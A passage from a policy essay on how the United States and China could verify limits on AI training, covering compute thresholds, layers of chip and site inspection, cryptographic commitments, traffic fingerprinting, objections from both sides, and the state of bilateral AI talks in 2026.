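| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

With a limit of 10^27, a secret cluster too small for satellites to find would also be too small to exceed the limit in a useful time. Outsiders would mainly need to look for clusters close to 100,000 H100e, which are hard to hide, and would have months to find one before it exceeded the limit. The threshold for declaring a cluster could then rise well above 16 H100e, which would spare universities and small companies much of the work of declaring theirs.

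However, the agreement would prevent much less training. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and would have allowed nearly every model that companies have released so far. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low. A rule that is easy to verify but permits the dangerous training would be useless to a government that shares this fear, though a government that mainly wants to slow an arms race might reasonably accept it.

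A higher limit would also have to come down over time. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. Governments that wanted to cap ability at the same level would then be back at the draft's limit and would again struggle to find small clusters. More efficient chips would make clusters even harder to find, because the same computing power would fit into a smaller building.

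The draft tries to prevent this by banning research that would make AI training more efficient. If the ban halved the pace of progress (a yearly factor of about 1.7 instead of three), the six years would become twelve and a half. But inspectors would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the time is limited and argues that the two countries should use it to solve the safety problems within a decade or two, before anyone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware.

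## Checking declared clusters without publishing their specifications

How much a state must reveal about a declared cluster depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits the number of chips, inspectors have to count them but don't need to know what they are computing. If it bans certain training runs, inspectors also need evidence of what the chips have computed, which is far more sensitive. Neither kind of agreement requires the state to publish anything, because it could share the information privately with the other government or an international inspectorate.

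Two long studies from July 2025 set out how such checks could work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research institute RAND, draws on interviews with 18 experts. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

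### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues consider clusters of thousands of chips that run for months, so their scheme suits a much higher threshold than the draft treaty's 16 H100e. They describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only if it is running approved software, which can then make the chip sign a record of the code and data behind each model. This layer gives the most detailed view of a cluster's work but is the hardest to trust, because the chip's maker may answer to the state under inspection. Such features also have a poor security history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Makers usually can't repair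 hardware flaws after a sale, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

The second and third layers use separate devices that inspectors could add to existing clusters. Network taps copy some of the data passing between chips so inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. Sensors measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals, which show roughly how much computing the chips are doing. Both sides could examine the designs and take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

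The last three layers rely on people. A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. Inspectors could also interview staff within an agreed scope, and each country's intelligence agencies would keep looking for evidence independently. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, so a large false declaration might be hard to keep secret. These layers will weaken if AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people are involved.

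Most of the six layers of protection need the host state's cooperation. If the host refuses to admit inspectors or their equipment, the other side must rely mainly on intelligence, satellite images and the occasional whistleblower who acts without a formal programme.

### Confirming a claim without seeing the data

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint alone. A developer can therefore give inspectors the fingerprint of its training records, which cryptographers call a commitment, and keep the records private. If it later has to produce the records, a matching fingerprint shows that it hasn't altered them since.

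A state could commit to a cluster's specifications in the same way, but it would need to attach a long random number to them before taking the fingerprint, and keep that number secret until it reveals the specifications. Otherwise, if a chip count were known to be between 10,000 and 20,000, an inspector could compute the fingerprint of every number in that range in under a second and see which one matched the state's.

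A commitment can't show that the original record was true. Someone has to examine the data to check that, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the computers. The developer's own staff control the doors, block radio signals and read everything that leaves. The model and its training data go in, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center" for similar work.

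This protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 takes up about 5.4 trillion bits. If inspectors received 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day, they would need about 15 million years to extract the model. But 14 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the exact number of chips in a cluster known to have between 10,000 and 20,000. A state that wants to hide a cluster's specifications even from inspectors must control which questions the inspectors ask, as well as how much data leaves the room.

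### A site visit in order

Suppose a state-owned data centre declares 10,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and the agreement covers both the number of chips and their use.

| Step | What inspectors learn | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Location, owner, chip type and number | Model weights, code and customers' data |
| Design check | Floor plan, power supply and cooling | What the cluster is for |
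| Chip count | Whether the declared chips are there | Everything stored on them |
| Power and network measurement | How busy the chips are and how much data they exchange | The content of that data |
| Re-running samples | Whether the sampled work matches the declaration | Model weights, code and training data |
| Continued monitoring | Whether chips leave or undeclared work begins | Users' names and requests |

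Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership, which list chips and their locations, from declarations of use. Declarations of use include a developer's most valuable secrets, so they would go into the trusted cluster, and inspectors would receive only cryptographic commitments to them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, compares a facility with its declared design, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms. Inspectors could do the same at a data centre, and could also look for spare capacity. At Horinger's ratio of about 1,500 watts per chip, 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts, so an owner who declared that many chips but had enough cooling for 30 megawatts would need to explain the excess.

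Inspectors can check the chip count by opening a random sample of servers. If the chips are in 1,250 servers of eight chips each and 5% of the servers aren't as declared, opening 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The host's staff can accompany the inspectors throughout, as happened in nuclear arms control.

Inspectors use power and network measurements to estimate how much work the chips have done, then compare that with the work the owner has declared. For example, V3's main training run would have occupied about a fifth of this cluster for 54 days. If the owner declared only that run but the meters showed every rack drawing full power, inspectors would ask what the other four-fifths was used for.

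This check's weakness is its margin of error, which matters more at larger sites. If the measurements were accurate to 5%, the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those 5,000 could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

**Re-running samples.** During training, the developer saves copies of the partly trained model. The trusted cluster can start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the following copy. If the developer divided V3's training into 1,000 stretches and faked a tenth of them, re-running 30 chosen at random would catch at least one fake 96% of the time. That would take about 80,000 chip-hours, or a month on 100 similar chips.

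The results only have to match approximately, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different hardware. A dishonest developer might also invent records that pass the test without having done the declared training. Baker and colleagues list further checks that would make this harder, but they don't know which would be enough.

**Continued monitoring.** Owners can move chips after the inspectors leave, so a count can become outdated. Tamper-evident cameras, which the IAEA already uses at nuclear sites, could show chips leaving the building. The taps and sensors would stay in place to detect new work.

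If an agreement limited only the number of chips, inspectors could skip the measurements and the re-running and rely on the design check, the count and the cameras. These three checks don't depend on new technology, so states could start with such an agreement much sooner. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that coarse measures such as total training compute give inspectors little evidence of whether a state is following rules on how it builds and uses AI. This objection is a good reason to add more intrusive checks when an agreement contains such rules, but it does little to justify them under a simple cap on chips.

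### Recording a cluster's traffic

The most detailed recent proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), describes a gateway device that fingerprints all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints. The owner stores the traffic and may later have to put selected parts through a secure evaluation.

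The design doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chip. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the owner can check that it contains only fingerprints. The inspectors worry that the owner will smuggle out results by hiding them in the timing of messages or in little-used header fields, so the device re-times the messages and overwrites those fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to each random number and commit to their contributions before revealing them, so neither can choose the number.

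Even a slow hidden channel could matter, because at one million bits per second someone could smuggle out a model the size of V3 in about two months. At 10,000 bits per second it would take 17 years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a fairly small amount for parts. This is encouraging, but much more work would be needed to build equipment that can withstand attacks by a government at the sites they have in mind, which have around 100,000 chips or more. The device also can't stop secret work inside the cluster. It only makes the results harder to send out by cable, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying them out on a disk. Users' requests could also contain hidden messages, a problem the paper leaves open.

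Taps inside the cluster could observe the work more directly, but far more data would pass through them. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to record samples or process the data as it passed. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to show from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared code.

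Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines taps with an evaluation room at the data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. He wants the system to use existing parts, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%. For Colossus, which has $7 billion of hardware, those limits would be $700 million and $70 million. These are targets in a working draft, which he published partly to get experts' criticism.

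Random audits are effective in this system because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time. If one job in a thousand were undeclared or false, checking 3,000 random jobs would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day.

That volume will also produce false alarms. If harmless faults affected one check in a million, ten million checks a day would produce about ten mismatches. A cheat could blame a real violation on a faulty component, but a government that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to study common faults in advance and agree on a procedure for investigating the rest, but he hasn't worked one out. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving, if necessary, to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns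 and partial penalties.

### Objections to letting inspectors in

Inspections could expose military secrets. A list of large clusters would help an enemy choose targets, and knowing the number of chips at a military site would help it estimate what the army can do with AI. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This is a fair answer for commercial campuses, most of which satellites can find anyway. It is less convincing for an intelligence agency's computers, where letting in a foreign inspector could itself be a risk. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, but that is easier for new buildings than for existing ones.

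China worries more specifically that Washington would use a declaration to trace smuggled Nvidia chips. Keeping the declaration from the public wouldn't prevent that. The United States could promise not to use declarations to enforce sanctions, though Beijing might not believe it. An international inspectorate could instead hold the details and tell Washington only whether China was complying. States may trust such a body more, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence agencies.

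China could also declare each site's total computing power without naming the chips, but inspectors would then not have the serial numbers they need to trace undeclared chips. China would probably have to give the serial numbers to someone, and an international inspectorate seems the most realistic choice.

The objection that the equipment is unproven is correct for now. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The effort so far has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one of the main lines of research on verification hardware, and expected $2–10 million more for a somewhat broader field in 2025. Five years may be realistic if governments fund the work, but would be optimistic at that level of funding.

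Finally, a state that won't publish a chip count may also refuse to let anyone count the chips. Refusing to publish is only weak evidence of this, because a state may be willing to tell another government what it wouldn't publish. Companies in the Gulf have given the US government information that the public can't see, although they did so to obtain American chips. The Soviet Union avoided a full missile count in 1972 but accepted inspectors in 1987.

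Harack and colleagues also recommend introducing verification gradually. China and the United States could begin by exchanging national totals in confidence. Each could then give the other a register in which every site was a separate commitment, and reveal only the entries that the other side picked. Neither could change an entry once the other side had picked it. If satellite images showed a large data centre, the owner's government would have to reveal the matching entry or explain why there wasn't one. Each side could then admit inspectors to one commercial site before deciding whether to allow more.

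This would let either government stop before it revealed anything it badly wanted to protect. It wouldn't help if one of them refused the first step, and Washington could refuse as easily as Beijing, because an equal agreement would mean letting Chinese inspectors count chips at Colossus.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

In July 2026 the letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to verify agreements on AI. The two governments have since started to talk about AI risks but have not agreed on any such tools.

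The United States and China took their main step at the September summit in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence," would meet by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). But the article points out that the September agreement includes no way to verify or enforce it, and describes the new arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce misunderstandings.

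Bessent said he would take the dialogue forward at the next summit, in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* says his aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping humans in control. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its chip controls again. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't say what they are, and other accounts of the meeting don't confirm the agreement.

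The most specific result was about weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. Inspecting data centres would do little to verify this, because inspectors can't tell from a chip count who approves a missile strike. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

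Neither government is known to have offered anything in Shenzhen on chip counts, declarations or inspections. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition makes an international inspectorate less likely while he is president, though the two countries could still reach a deal with each other.

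Talks can still be useful without inspections. Former American officials told Chow that discussing AI safety gives Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Beijing can presumably learn about the United States this way too, but it may say less if it thinks the Americans are there mainly to gather intelligence.

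Both governments would also have to learn more about their own companies. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. CAISI has a budget of only $15 million a year. Chinese officials have more power over companies, but several agencies share supervision of AI, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. Chip counts are simpler to collect than information about safety incidents, but each government would still have to require its own companies to report their chip counts before it could declare them to the other government.
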